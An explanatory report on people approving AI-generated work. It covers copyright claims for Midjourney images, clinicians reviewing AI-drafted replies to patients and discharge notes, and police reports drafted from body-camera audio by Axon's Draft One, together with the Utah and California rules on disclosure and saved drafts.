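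In Allen's case, the Office says the record contains no evidence that his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th. Its argument that he could only accept or reject a whole image at each stage is somewhat overstated, because by its own account he also used the variations feature, which generated new images similar in style and composition to one he had picked. His choice therefore influenced the new images, though he could not decide how they would differ from the one he picked.

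Allen also compares Midjourney to a camera. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a studio portrait of Oscar Wilde, although a machine had recorded the image, because the photographer had arranged the pose, costume, draperies and light. Several law professors told the Office that a sufficiently detailed prompt can specify similar details and should make its writer an author. The Office answers that a photographer arranges the actual scene, whereas a prompt only describes a scene, which the system then invents. Midjourney's own advice to users supports the Office's view. The company recommends against very long prompts and warns that asking for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake. Allen did not claim to have specified the number of figures in his picture or the colours of particular dresses. An artist who disclosed a long prompt and could show that the picture followed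 it closely would have a stronger case.

Another argument is that artists have always benefited from accidents. Jackson Pollock could not predict where every drop of paint would land, and a wildlife photographer cannot control when a leopard walks past. In a 1951 case about engravings, an appeals court suggested that a copyist startled by thunder could adopt the resulting slip as original work. Allen relies on that remark to claim the parts of his picture that he did not plan.

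The Office replies that Pollock chose the colours and layers and moved his own arm, while the photographer chose the angle, place and exposure. The engraver at least made the slip, which is different from adopting what another person or a machine has made. One law professor compared such adoption to walking into a gallery with the idea of an elephant at sunset and finding a painting that fits. Allen concedes in his filing that picking a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

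The Office says the issue is control, not predictability, and this is a better basis for its position than its example of the two different cats. Midjourney lets users fix the random starting point, known as a seed, so the same prompt gives nearly the same picture each time. A user who fixes the seed gets a predictable result but still has not decided what the cat looks like.

Newer software makes the Office's argument about dice less convincing. Some image models released since early 2025 can revise an existing picture on request, so a user might ask the model to move the cat's pipe to the other paw and change nothing else. The Office notes in its brief that Allen's case does not concern these models. Such edits seem closer to Keirsey's method than to Allen's, and a user who makes enough of them may well qualify as an author. But some newer systems rewrite the user's prompt before they generate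 anything, which could weaken such claims.

### A Chinese court's answer

The Beijing Internet Court accepted much of the artists' argument in November 2023. The plaintiff, Li, had made an image with Stable Diffusion and sued Liu for using it. The court started from the same premise as American law, that an author must be human, and found that Li was the author. Li had used more than 150 prompts and adjusted the prompts and settings after seeing the results. The court concluded from these choices that the picture reflected Li's "intellectual achievements" and personal expression.

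Allen entered more than four times as many prompts but received no registration. The number of prompts matters less than the test each authority applies. The Beijing court asked whether the user's choices had shaped the picture in a personal way, while the Office asks whether the user controlled how the idea became a picture. Someone with firm tastes and an unpredictable tool could pass the first test and fail the second. The Beijing ruling does not bind other Chinese courts, but official Japanese guidelines from 2024 take a similar approach, listing the number of attempts and the user's selection among the outputs as factors to consider.

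### Measuring the human share in bits

Both authorities judge a person's contribution case by case. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose calculating it instead. They use information theory, in which less probable outcomes carry more information. A fair coin toss carries one bit, and an output with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits.

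If *x* is what the person supplied and *y* is what the AI produced, the human contribution is

φ = I(*x*; *y*) / I(*y*).

Suppose that an output carries 400 bits and that the prompt accounts for 100 of them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I(*y*) | Information in the output, from the probability that the model would produce it with no prompt | 400 bits |
| I(*y* given *x*) | Information left in the output once the model has the prompt | 300 bits |
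| I(*x*; *y*) | The reduction due to the prompt: I(*y*) − I(*y* given *x*) | 100 bits |
| φ | The prompt's share of the information in the output | 100 / 400 = 0.25 |

For text, a language model assigns a probability to each successive word or piece of a word, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole passage.

Xie and colleagues define φ for a prompt and an output. As an illustration, their definition can be extended to choosing among several outputs, which they do not address. If the same prompt produces 16 candidates, the chance that a particular output is among them is at most 16 times its chance of appearing in a single attempt. Choosing it can therefore add at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, which raises φ from 0.25 to no more than 104/400, or 0.26. Allen's 624 grids contained 2,496 images, so choosing one of them adds at most about 11.3 bits to whatever his prompts contributed.

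The measure did well in tests on text. Xie and colleagues had language models rework poems, news articles and abstracts of papers and patents from less and less material: the full text to polish, a summary, a title, or only a subject. As expected, φ fell as the person supplied less. Three human annotators also judged which output in each of 1,500 pairs contained more human contribution, and agreed with the measure in 95.93% of cases. The researchers raised that figure by using only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which left out the closest calls. The paper does not test images, for which the probabilities are harder to obtain. Midjourney builds a picture gradually out of random noise and does not calculate the picture's probability.

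The larger difficulty is that the amount of information in a choice doesn't measure its creative importance. Choosing one image from a grid of four conveys at most two bits, yet it may separate a prize-winning picture from three unremarkable ones. Editors and photographers routinely make valuable choices of this kind when they go through a day's shots. The measure gives such choices almost no weight, which happens to match the Copyright Office's position on selecting a single image.

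For other contributions, φ would not match the Office's judgment. A prompt that listed a hundred objects could have a high φ, although the Office might regard all hundred as ideas. Courts do not decide copyright by counting bits, hours or prompts. A person who typed out a telephone directory and asked an AI to tidy the layout would score very highly, because the names and numbers are nearly impossible to guess, but would still have no copyright in them.

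The measure could be more useful as evidence. Xie and colleagues extend it to texts whose prompts are unknown by estimating the minimum a person must have supplied for a model to have plausibly written them. An author who had kept no drafts could cite this minimum, but would still have to show that it was expression and not only ideas or facts.

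## Draft replies to patients, approved by a clinician

Replies to patients are the best-measured example of AI in the drafting role, because hospital record systems can log the AI's draft, the reply the clinician sent and the time of each click. Hospitals therefore rarely have the problem of an author who kept no drafts and cannot show what the AI supplied.

Hospitals adopted these tools because clinicians were struggling to keep up with patient messages. Patients in the United States wrote 153% more messages to their clinicians in 2025 than in 2020 (Olsen, 2026, *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*). Office visits also rose over that period, so the messages do not seem to have replaced appointments. Physicians at UC San Diego Health receive about 200 messages a week, according to UC San Diego's *Study Reveals AI Enhances Physician-Patient Communication*.

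### From a patient's message to a reply

A patient writes through a portal, a secure website linked to the medical record. In the system that several hospitals tested with the records company Epic, one language model classifies the message as a general question or as one about test results, medication or paperwork. The system adds details from the patient's chart, such as age, allergies, medicines and upcoming appointments, to the prompt for that category. A stronger model, GPT-4 in most of the published trials, then drafts a reply. At UC San Diego this took about a minute.

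The clinician sees the patient's message and the draft together, with one button to start from the draft and another to start from a blank page. At the university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, the software did not let clinicians send a draft without first opening it as a reply. The hospital also required them to review it. The reply then goes out under the clinician's name.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) prints some drafts from UC San Diego beside the replies physicians sent. One patient had written that their knee had stopped hurting but their elbow still hurt. The draft included a sentence expressing pleasure about the knee and suggested that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary for the elbow. The physician kept the sentence about the knee and rewrote the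 rest, explaining that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury and that an examination should come first.

Another draft, to a patient about to travel to Thailand, included an offer to prescribe a higher dose of a medicine and a promise that the doctor would review the patient's records. The physician kept the holiday greetings and the good wishes for the trip, but raised a concern about side effects and replaced the promise with the result of a review already done. In both cases the AI wrote most of the courtesies and the physician made the medical decisions, which is roughly the division of work hospitals want.

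### How often clinicians use the drafts, and whether they save time

Four hospital systems have published detailed figures from live use. Stanford's five-week pilot in 2023 is one of the 23 studies in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). At UC San Diego, Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 52 volunteers to get the tool immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 physicians who never had it. The New York University study covers more than 55,000 patient messages and is reported in NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* and in the abstract of *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed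 919 replies in Groningen.

| Hospital system | Clinicians | Replies started from the draft | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 162 | 20% | No change |
| UC San Diego | 52 with the tool, 70 without | Not an outcome of the study | Reading 21.8% longer; no reliable change in writing |
| NYU Langone | 75 | 19.4% | Median of 331 seconds from a draft, 355 without |
| Groningen | 100 | 58% | Median of 153 seconds when clinicians kept at least a tenth of the draft, 157 from a blank page |

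Groningen is much less of an exception than it first appears. Clinicians there started from the draft in 529 of 919 replies, but in 302 of those the final text had less than a 10% word match with the draft. Some of them may have pressed the wrong button. Only the remaining 227 replies, or 25% of the total, kept a meaningful part of the AI's text. Use also varied widely between departments, although all had the same prompts. Neurologists started from the draft 95% of the time and oncologists 21%.

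In Groningen, extra reading time offset the time that drafts saved in writing. Clinicians who kept a good part of the draft spent a median of 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 seconds for those who started from a blank page, but they had first spent 53 seconds reading, compared with 34. The slowest group, at 171 seconds in total, started from the draft and then deleted most of it.

Reading a draft takes time even when the clinician rejects it. In New York, a reply that began with a draft took 24 seconds less than one that did not. Clinicians used the draft in only about one in five of the replies for which the system showed one, so the average saving across those replies was less than five seconds. Spending six seconds on each rejected draft would cancel that saving. At UC San Diego, median reading time rose by about five seconds in the group that received the tool immediately. The New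 York system also drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no reply.

Two reports from autumn 2026 describe the same pattern. Overton (2026) reports in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* that clinicians who used the drafts replied faster, but that adopting the tool was associated with slower replies, and work after hours did not fall. Yesil (2026) likewise warns in *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* that introducing drafts across a hospital network can slow communication unless clinicians engage with them. Faster replies with drafts and slower replies after adoption are compatible, because clinicians probably use drafts for the easiest messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway, while everyone with the tool has more to read.

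*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of what physicians changed in the drafts. Messages that interpreted clinical findings took the most time each, but corrections about scheduling took the most time in total because they were so frequent. A hospital could avoid many of the scheduling corrections by giving the model an accurate calendar, which is easier than improving its medical judgment.

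Clinicians often like the drafts even when they save no time. At Stanford, scores for workload and exhaustion fell significantly, although only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys and the pilot had no comparison group. One physician at UC San Diego liked the empathetic tone because "it makes me feel better sending it", while others found the drafts "overly nice". Replies also became 17.9% longer at UC San Diego. In Groningen, the median reply had 54 words when clinicians kept much of the draft and 34 when they started from a blank page. Patients may welcome the extra detail, but neither study surveyed them.

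### How much of a draft a clinician would keep

Researchers at Dartmouth tried to estimate the work of editing without putting the tool in front of doctors. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. A language model, trained for the purpose, matched the content of the two texts sentence by sentence. It counted the content that matched (*M*), the content a clinician would have to delete from the draft (*D*) and the content the clinician would have to add (*A*). The score, called edit-F1, is

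2*M* / (2*M* + *D* + *A*).

Suppose a draft has ten sentences, the clinician would have written five, and two of them match. The clinician must delete eight sentences and add three, and the score is 4/15, or 0.27. The best system in the study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that listed the usual themes of clinicians' replies, scored 0.26. Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that the best models would reduce clinicians' edits by 25–26%.

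That figure compares editing the draft with deleting all of it and then writing the whole reply, so it is not the saving over writing from scratch. In the example, deleting and rewriting everything would take 15 changes, and the two matching sentences reduce that to 11. A clinician who pressed the other button would start with a blank reply and write five sentences. The draft saves time only if reading it and deleting eight sentences is quicker than writing the two that match.

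The estimate also comes from 100 partly synthetic messages, because the researchers did not send real patients' data to commercial models. On real messages, they tested three small models that could run inside the hospital, and these averaged no more than 0.14.

A draft can be correct and still score low. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was only 0.24. Competent clinicians evidently reply to the same patient quite differently, so even a medically sound draft from a model would need editing to suit the clinician who signs it.

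Some differences bear on safety. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while the small models, without special training or prompting, did so in 2%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, and clinicians in 34%. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took medicine for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medicine might require a change of diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

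Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study, estimates that drafts begin to help substantially when the physician has to edit less than 30% of the content. Physicians who work with him say drafts save them about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. Both figures are informed guesses, and the Dartmouth team plans to measure actual editing time next.

### What physicians miss

The problem in the nausea draft would have been hard for a hurried reviewer to catch because nothing in the draft was obviously false. In a 2025 simulation, Joshua Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians notice such problems. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they asked 20 practising primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI drafts, four of which contained significant errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated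 advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not address urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that each physician missed about two thirds of the flawed drafts on average, and only one corrected all four. Five physicians noticed the child's ketoacidosis, which was among the hardest errors to catch. Yet 90% of the participants said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought they were safe to use.

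Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft unedited. At least 13 left each error unresolved, so at least four must have edited each draft without fixing its error. Careless clicking doesn't explain those cases, because the physicians were working on the text. A reviewer can improve the tone of a reply about stomach bugs without considering whether the child has one.

The effect on patients depends on how many drafts contain errors in the first place. If clinicians approve *N* drafts, a share *e* contain an error and reviewers miss a share *m* of those, the number of errors that reach patients is

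*N* × *e* × *m*.

Suppose clinicians review 1,000 drafts and 5%, or 50, contain an error. If they miss 65% of the errors, about 33 reach patients, rising to about 38 if they miss 75%.

The 5% error rate is an assumption, but not an unreasonably high one for the models in these trials. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, summarised by Hu and colleagues, oncologists judged that about 7% of GPT-4's draft replies to invented cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. But clinicians at Stanford and NYU used only about a fifth of the drafts they were offered. If the system offers 1,000 drafts and clinicians start from 200, the same rates give ten errors, of which about seven get through. Even fewer would get through if clinicians tended to reject the flawed drafts.

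### Why the simulation may not predict practice

Four of the 18 drafts that Biro's participants reviewed (22%) contained an error. If errors are rarer in practice, physicians may miss a larger share of them, because people watch less closely when a machine is usually right. Biro and colleagues suspect that this happened even in the simulation, since most of the drafts were fine. Better models could raise the miss rate, but patients would probably still benefit. If errors fell from 5% of drafts to 1%, and physicians then missed 90% of them, nine errors per 1,000 drafts would get through instead of 33 or more.

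Other differences suggest that physicians do better at work than in the simulation. They may know the patient, they can ignore the draft and start again, and they have more reason to be careful than participants replying to fictitious patients, because a mistake could hurt someone. In a live pilot by Afshar and colleagues, also included in the review by Hu and colleagues, only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. Most drafts in that pilot went unused, so the figure is not directly comparable with Biro's, but it does not suggest that clinicians were approving everything they saw.

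The simulation also included only four errors, and the two-thirds figure is an average over them, so a different set might have produced a very different result. Planting errors in live drafts, which some police software does as a safeguard, would give a better estimate, as long as the system stopped the flawed reply before it reached a patient.

### Why counting edits does not measure safety

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), posted in October, reports a trial in a paediatric emergency department that shows how much the kind of error matters. The trial tested discharge documents, which record what happened during a visit and what should happen next. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children's cases to either the department's usual templates or drafts by an AI model running on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 of the cases, including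 58 with AI drafts.

Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing them. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support in the record, but corrected only six of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly. They therefore missed 18% of the unsupported additions and 73% of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. At these rates, clinicians would miss about nine of the 50 errors in the earlier calculation if all were unsupported additions, and about 36 if all were wrongly expanded abbreviations.

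A likely reason is that an invented event stands out to a doctor who was there, while a wrong expansion of an abbreviation fits the sentence. "RA", for example, can mean room air, right atrium or rheumatoid arthritis. A doctor who typed the abbreviation knows what it meant and may read the intended words instead of the ones on the screen.

A count of edits includes only what clinicians noticed, so the 83% of drafts they changed in this trial would have given a hospital false reassurance. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues also infer too much when they take the editing in Groningen as a sign that the tool was safe to use. Their software compared each draft with the reply that the clinician sent, so an error that survived review would have counted as a match. Finding such errors requires checking the final text against the patient's record, or against errors already known to be in the draft.

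None of the 117 final records in the paediatric trial contained a discrepancy that the assessors considered serious. The missed abbreviations were errors, but apparently not dangerous ones. Only 58 of the records were AI-assisted, however, so the true rate of serious errors in such records could still be as high as about 5%. Families who received the AI-assisted documents understood them about as well as the other families understood theirs.

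### When the unedited draft is as good

A study in Seoul raises the possibility that clinicians sometimes make a draft worse. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (October 2025), Song, Park and colleagues had six emergency physicians write discharge notes for 50 past cases. An hour later, the physicians edited AI drafts for the same cases, presented in a different order. Three other physicians then rated the physicians' own notes, the unedited drafts and the edited drafts from 1 to 5, without knowing which was which.

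| | Written by a physician | AI draft, unedited | AI draft, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The edited notes were better than the physicians' own on every measure, and the median writing time fell from 69.5 seconds to 32. But the physicians had worked through each case an hour earlier, which may account for some of the improvement.

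More surprisingly, the unedited drafts scored higher than the edited ones on completeness and correctness. A physician who shortens a draft will usually lose some detail, so lower completeness is acceptable given the gain in conciseness. Lower correctness would be more worrying, but the evidence for it is weak. The raters saw each unedited draft six times, once for each physician, and may have come to recognise it. When Song and colleagues used only the first rating of each case, the edited and unedited drafts differed reliably only in conciseness. The raters also agreed least with one another about correctness.

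One of the 50 drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians removed them, but the least experienced did not. Clinicians in the paediatric trial also removed most of the invented details, though a single invention here is too few to support a firm comparison. The drafts also left out relevant items in six cases, but the physicians' own notes had omitted the same items more than half the time.

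The editing left much of the AI's wording in place. Five of the six physicians signed an edited note that was closer to the AI's draft than to the note they had written themselves about the same patient an hour earlier.

Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* reports results more favourable to AI. The study covered 1,294 hospital stays, half with a summary by GPT-4o-mini and half with the clinician's original. Twelve doctors who did not know the source would have approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the human ones. The gap is a reminder that overworked clinicians also write poor documents. But approval is a weak measure of accuracy, since most of Biro's physicians also approved the reply about the stomach bug.

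Both studies suggest that a hospital should compare AI drafts with the documents its staff produce on an ordinary day, but neither supports removing the clinician. Without a clinician's review, the Seoul draft with the imaginary splint would have entered the record. Discharge notes are also an easier test than messages, because a note summarises facts already in the chart, while a reply may depend on the answer to a question nobody has asked yet.

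### What patients are told

At UC San Diego, every reply that began as a draft carried a default line stating that part of it was "generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" the named physician. This line is both a disclosure and something close to a sign-off. However, the software supplied it, and the draft about the knee and elbow already ended with it, though with another person's name, before the physician had edited anything. A physician who sent such a draft unread would also be sending a statement that they had reviewed and edited it.

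Without such a line, patients often cannot tell whether a reply came from AI. In one study in the review by Hu and colleagues, patient advisers could not distinguish AI replies from human ones for 76% of messages. Labels can also change how people judge the same kind of text. In another study in the review, on urology questions, volunteers rated replies labelled as human as more empathetic than those labelled as a chatbot's.

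Cavalier and colleagues tested disclosure in a survey at Duke, with 1,455 respondents from a patient advisory committee. They wrote three patient messages of low, medium and high seriousness. Physicians answered each message, and GPT-3.5 wrote replies that two physicians lightly edited. Respondents preferred the AI replies at every level of seriousness, whether or not they were told that AI was involved. Disclosure lowered their satisfaction slightly, and they liked the shortest disclosure best. These respondents had volunteered to advise a hospital and were reading replies to imaginary patients, so people waiting for their own test results might feel differently. Still, the survey gives hospitals little reason to fear that patients will reject a reply because it mentions AI.

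## Police reports drafted from body-camera recordings

Police officers also approve AI drafts, but they usually leave much less of a record than clinicians do. A police report is often the only official account of an incident. Prosecutors rely on it to choose charges, and judges rely on it to decide whether to hold a suspect. The law professor Andrew Ferguson points out in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* that American courts resolve more than 95% of criminal cases through plea bargains, so nobody may ever compare the report with what happened.

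The best-known product is Draft One, from Axon, the company formerly called Taser, which also dominates the market for body cameras.

### From a recording to a signed report

After an officer selects a body-camera recording, Axon's Draft One transcribes the sound, and a language model turns the transcript into a first-person narrative in the usual police report format. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4 when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) examined the product (Stanley, 2024, *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*). An Axon executive told prosecutors that the company turns off "all the creativity" and adds instructions about what a good report contains.

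Draft One does not process the video, so a suspect's appearance or the state of a room gets into the draft only if someone mentioned it aloud. Otherwise, the draft has a bracketed blank for the officer to fill in.

The officer edits the text and then signs an acknowledgement, which a department can reword or turn off. Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) prints the default wording. The officer confirms that Draft One generated the report, that they have reviewed it in detail and made any necessary edits, that it accurately represents their recollection, and that they are willing to testify to its accuracy. The officer then pastes the text into the department's own database, where a supervisor normally reviews it.

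### The time it is meant to save

Many departments are short of officers, and Axon and a smaller rival, Code Four, both say that police spend up to 40% of their time writing reports. Axon claims that Draft One halves the writing time, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). That would free up a fifth of the week for an officer who spends 40% of it on reports. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, has suggested it could free up a quarter, as Cushing, Maass and Masnick report on Techdirt.

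Some officers describe larger savings. The police in Heber City, Utah, tried both products in late 2025. Their chief, Parker Sever, said in KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026) that a report that used to take an hour now takes about ten minutes. One of his sergeants estimated the saving at six to eight hours a week. Another, who had used Draft One for about a week, thought its drafts were more detailed than his own reports, because an officer typing from memory includes only the key facts.

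Stanley reports that Adams and colleagues ran a randomised trial in one police department and found that officers with the technology wrote their reports no faster than officers without it. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and did not keep it. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) says that the software saved them no time.

The trial deserves more weight than the sergeants' estimates, since people who like a tool tend to remember the days when it helped most. But the trial covered only one department and an early version of the software. Although it found no change in the average time, officers could have saved a lot of time on some reports and lost time on others. Newer tools may be faster. The time they save depends partly on how carefully officers check the drafts.

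### Blanks and planted errors

Axon built two safeguards against nominal approval into Draft One. The first is the set of bracketed blanks, which an officer must fill in or delete before continuing. Deleting a blank takes only a moment, so a draft with none left does not show that the officer read the rest of the text.

As a second, optional safeguard, a department can have the software insert an absurd sentence into the draft, such as one about a flying squirrel entering the scene. An officer who reads the draft should notice the sentence and remove it. Smith admitted that the feedback on this feature was "not-great" and that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it".

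The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, used Draft One's setting that plants errors in drafts during a 90-day trial with six deputies. Sergeant Skyler Talbot told the Park Record that the planted errors forced deputies to read and correct each draft before they could go on, which made the time savings less impressive. The office considered the setting essential and decided against buying Draft One. In Heber City the setting was off, and Sever said he had not known it existed.

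Six deputies are too few to prove much, but their experience suggests that officers elsewhere save time partly by reading the drafts less carefully. The head of Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers worries mainly that an officer who has cut an hour's work to ten minutes will then try to cut it to 30 seconds. Sever replies that supervisors and records staff also read the reports and send faulty ones back, and that his department would discipline an officer who kept failing to review them.

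### A frog and a misheard "yeah"

Absurd errors also turn up by accident. In December 2025, Heber City police told a television station about a draft report that said an officer had turned into a frog. According to FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, the body camera had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Axios brought the story to a national audience in January 2026 with *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog*.

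The story's origin is uncertain. According to the Park Record, Sever had told the city council a very similar story in October, but that version involved the police in West Jordan, another Utah city, and a *Harry Potter* film on the television. The same thing may have happened twice, or the story may have changed in the retelling.

The frog was unlikely to mislead a court because anyone who read the draft would notice it. A planted squirrel is just as easy to notice, so it can show that an officer read the draft, but not that the officer compared it with what happened.

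Plausible errors are more dangerous. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, gives several examples. If a suspect keeps saying "yeah" to show that they are listening, the draft could present them as agreeing or even confessing. The software might take slang literally. It might also write that someone "made a threatening gesture", although it has only the audio and would be guessing. Speech recognition is also markedly less accurate with African American English, as Stanley notes, so its speakers face a higher risk of such mistakes.

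An officer could remove every squirrel and still leave in all of these errors, just as most physicians missed plausible errors in draft replies to patients. Officers were at the scene, which helps, but they may not remember whether a suspect's "yeah" answered a question.

The reliable way to check a draft is to replay the recording, which takes time. Fortune (2024) describes an Oklahoma City sergeant whose body camera recorded a search lasting nearly an hour. Draft One wrote the report in eight seconds, while he would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes on it. Playing the whole recording once at normal speed would have taken longer than writing the report. In a case like this, an officer can save a lot of time only by checking the draft mostly from memory.

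### A draft that disappears

In July 2025, EFF published an investigation of Draft One based on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that the software does not save its drafts, so the original is lost once the officer pastes the text elsewhere and closes the window. After that, the officer's memory is the only evidence of which sentences came from the AI.

Axon chose not to store the original draft because, one of its product managers explained, it does not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Disclosure means handing evidence to the defence. Since *Brady v. Maryland* in 1963, American prosecutors have had to give defendants any information they hold that suggests innocence or could affect the sentence. A draft that describes events differently from the final report might have to be disclosed.

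Another Axon representative argued that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to keep every version of a report. The comparison is unfair because, as EFF replies, Draft One's text comes from a company's system, so the officer is editing sentences he or she didn't write.

Draft One keeps a log, which Axon describes as an unalterable audit trail of who used the tool, when, and with what evidence. EFF found that, for any report, the log records that an officer requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement. If one officer replays the recording and rewrites half the draft, while another signs without reading it, the log contains the same entries for both, and both reports end with the same statement. A supervisor therefore can't tell from these records which officer checked the draft.

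A court has the same problem when a report wrongly says that a driver agreed to a search. The AI may have transcribed the driver incorrectly and the officer missed the error, or the officer may have typed the sentence. Missing the error would be careless, but typing the sentence might be a lie, for which an officer can face severe punishment. Without the AI's draft, an officer who lied can blame the software, and an honest officer cannot prove that the error came from the software.

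Some departments cannot find the reports that AI helped to write. Palm Beach County, Florida, requires a disclosure in each one, so its sheriff's office could search for that wording, and it found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list. Ferguson cites an investigation that found Lafayette and Fort Collins, Colorado, had deliberately turned off the default disclosures. Axon does track which reports use Draft One, and it exported the data for one Colorado department that was struggling to answer a journalist's request.

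Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, responded to such uncertainty by refusing all police narratives written with AI assistance.

Saved drafts would let a department measure how well its officers review them. If an auditor compared 200 drafts with their recordings and found 40 errors, ten of which were still in the signed reports, the officers would have missed 25% of the errors. Without the drafts, the auditor could find the ten remaining errors but could not tell whether the software or the officers made them, or that officers had caught another 30.

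The drafts would also help outsiders check the company. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, warns that a vendor has an interest in how reports describe its other products. A large set of drafts could show, for instance, whether the software tends to play down the use of the vendor's equipment.

### What California and Utah require

A California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires police to keep the first draft. The governor signed it on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Utah's earlier law, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires much less, though both states require each police agency to have a written policy.

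| | Utah, from May 2025 | California, from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A disclaimer that the report contains AI-generated content | The name of every AI program used, and a set sentence stating that AI wrote the report fully or in part |
| Officer's verification | Certifies having read and reviewed the report for accuracy | Signs that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct |
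| First AI draft | No rule | The agency keeps it for as long as the report |
| Audit trail | No rule | Who used the AI, and any video and audio it used |
| Vendor's use of police data | No rule | Only for the agency's purposes, under a court order, or to fix and improve the system |

A Californian officer makes the stronger promise, because vouching for a report's facts goes further than confirming that one has reviewed it. But an officer can sign either statement without reading the report, and only California requires agencies to keep the first draft, which would help to expose this. The law defines that draft as one "produced solely by artificial intelligence", so an agency cannot save a partly corrected version instead. Under the law, the draft also does not count as the officer's statement, which should make it harder for a defence lawyer to attribute a deleted error to the officer.

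The law does not require a record of who changed a report, although an earlier version, quoted in a California Legislature analysis, would have. The Assembly narrowed the audit trail, according to a later California Legislature analysis, before passing the bill 50 to 17. An officer who generates several drafts from one recording has to keep only the first, even if the report was based on the third. The law also sets no penalty for an agency that fails to keep drafts, and no rule for how courts should treat that agency's reports.

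People disagreed about whether Draft One could meet the requirements. When the governor signed the law, EFF said Axon would have to change the product, officers would have to save the drafts themselves, or departments would have to stop using it. A statement in one legislative analysis claimed that Draft One could already do everything the bill required. Police in Fresno, who adopted AI reports early, said they needed only a minor change to put the disclosure on every page, according to Putman's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. They mentioned their disclosures and audit trails, but Putman does not quote them on saved drafts. Axon said it was committed to complying. Little evidence has emerged in 2026 of whether departments are keeping the drafts.

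Utah considered a different approach in 2026. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required each agency to publish a list of the safeguards its software offers, including planted errors and minimum editing, and to say whether the agency required them. Publishing the list would almost certainly have made a police chief aware that the planted-error setting existed. The state Senate passed the bill 28–0, but the House defeated it on 6 March by striking its enacting clause, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

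### Disclosure in an Arizona court

In autumn 2026, a court in Maricopa County, Arizona, had to decide how to treat a police report that disclosed the use of AI but came without the AI draft. A state trooper had stopped a driver in Phoenix on 29 October for driving at about 100 miles an hour. The trooper reported a smell of alcohol, open containers in the car and six out of six signs of intoxication in roadside tests. The report ended by stating that a tool called Truleo AI had helped to write it and that all the facts came from the trooper's account.

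Henderson (2026), in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, quotes court commissioner Daniel Fenzel as being "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the allegations. Fenzel therefore could not find probable cause, the reasonable grounds a court needs to hold a suspect, and released the driver. The prosecution could still go ahead later.

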